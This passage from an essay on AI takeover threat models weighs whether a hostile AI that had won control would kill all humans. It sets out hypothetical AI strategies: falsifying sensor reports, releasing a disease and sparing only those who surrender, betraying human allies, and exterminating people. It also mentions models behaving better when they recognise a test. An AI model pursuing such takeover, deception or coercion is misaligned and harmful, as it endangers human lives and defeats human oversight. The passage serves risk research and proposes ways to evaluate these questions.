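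Buterin concedes that such a war would still be extremely dangerous, and that his disease defences wouldn't stop mosquito-sized armed drones, though he thinks drones couldn't kill so suddenly. His objection is strongest against an AI that strikes while people still run their own defences. By the time of the killing in *AI 2027*, the AI already controls the world and could switch off the sensors or falsify their reports. The scenario's ending is therefore more useful as an illustration of what an AI could do once it had control than as a forecast of how it would win a war.

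### Would it pay to kill people who had lost?

An AI that had won might still kill people for their land and energy, or to stop them from building a rival. *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay on LessWrong, gives both reasons and adds in a footnote that killing people would be much easier than setting up a monitoring system they couldn't get around.

That second reason conflicts with Shulman's view of surveillance. If an AI could easily watch everyone, it would have less need to kill people because they couldn't secretly build a rival. If it couldn't watch everyone, insurgents would have a better chance. The risk of a rival also comes mainly from people with chip factories and large data centres. An AI could seize or destroy those facilities and leave a Saharan herder alone, so only its demand for resources is a reason to kill everyone.

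In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, estimates that about half of all people would die if hostile AIs took over, and that the chance of human extinction within 300 years would be about 25%. He attributes about 15 percentage points of that chance to industrial growth that nobody restrains to protect people, about five to killing during the takeover or to hold on to power, and about four to AIs that actively want people dead.

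Greenblatt thinks a weak wish to keep people alive would usually be enough to prevent extinction from industrial growth, because protecting them would probably slow the AI's expansion by less than a month and would lose it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually gather from space. Such an AI might still boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. Greenblatt says a weak wish wouldn't be enough if the AI were too impatient to accept even a month's delay, if several AIs were racing each other for resources, or if the AI never got round to something it cared about so little.

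He thinks it about 85% likely that AIs would have at least this weak wish, either because they picked it up in training or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would reward them for sparing people. A commenter put it at no more than 10–15%, arguing that if training had made an AI care about real people, it probably wouldn't have taken over. Nobody has good evidence about what a superintelligence would want, so both numbers are guesses. But people who agree about who would win the war could still differ several-fold on the chance that anyone would survive a defeat, because that chance depends little on military strength.

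An AI that killed everyone too early could also lose the war, since it might not yet be self-sufficient and would have no hostages left to threaten. Shulman describes an AI that releases a disease and protects only those who surrender, which could bring over whole governments. That strategy works only if people see that those who surrender survive. The AI could betray them later, as the Spaniards eventually subjugated their own allies, but it would tend to put off extermination until after the war because it would need people to believe its promises. Killing fewer people might also help it keep its human allies for a time.

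### Narrowing the disagreement

Part of the argument about survivors could be tested. Volunteers could hide for a month in forests, deserts, mountains and cities, some with phones and some without, while a team with the best AI tools and satellite images looked for them. Organisers would record how many people the team found each week and what gave each one away. If the team found nearly everybody, even in the forests, an AI that wanted to kill the last survivors probably could. If people without phones mostly stayed hidden, the case for extinction would depend much more on side effects such as heat.

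RAND could repeat its study with an AI that already controls governments, factories and monitoring stations and has a hundred years to act. The researchers would then spend less time on deception and more on how long the AI's machines could run without people and where people could still grow food as the planet changed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of power as separate outcomes, and names the capacity to recover among the factors that determine how severe a disaster becomes. Researchers can study that capacity now, for instance by working out which remote communities could manage for a generation without imported medicine, tools or fuel.

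Forecasters could also answer a more direct question than the chance of extinction by 2100. They could assume that hostile AIs had taken over on a particular date and estimate how many people would be alive one, ten and a hundred years later. This would separate doubts about whether an AI could win from doubts about what it would do next, but it might not bring forecasters together. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the original tournament barely changed either side's views. In a later study, sceptics and worried forecasters looked for questions that events would soon answer. They expected one of the best to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap between them.

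The disagreement over whether an AI would care slightly about people is harder to test, but researchers could start by giving AI models long simulated projects in which sparing some bystanders slightly lowers the final score and no instruction mentions the bystanders. Raising the penalty step by step would show how much of the score each model would give up to spare them. Researchers would have to disguise the purpose, because a model that recognised the test might behave better than usual. They would also need to repeat the test with each new generation of models, since a concern for bystanders that shrank as models became more capable would count against Greenblatt's estimate.
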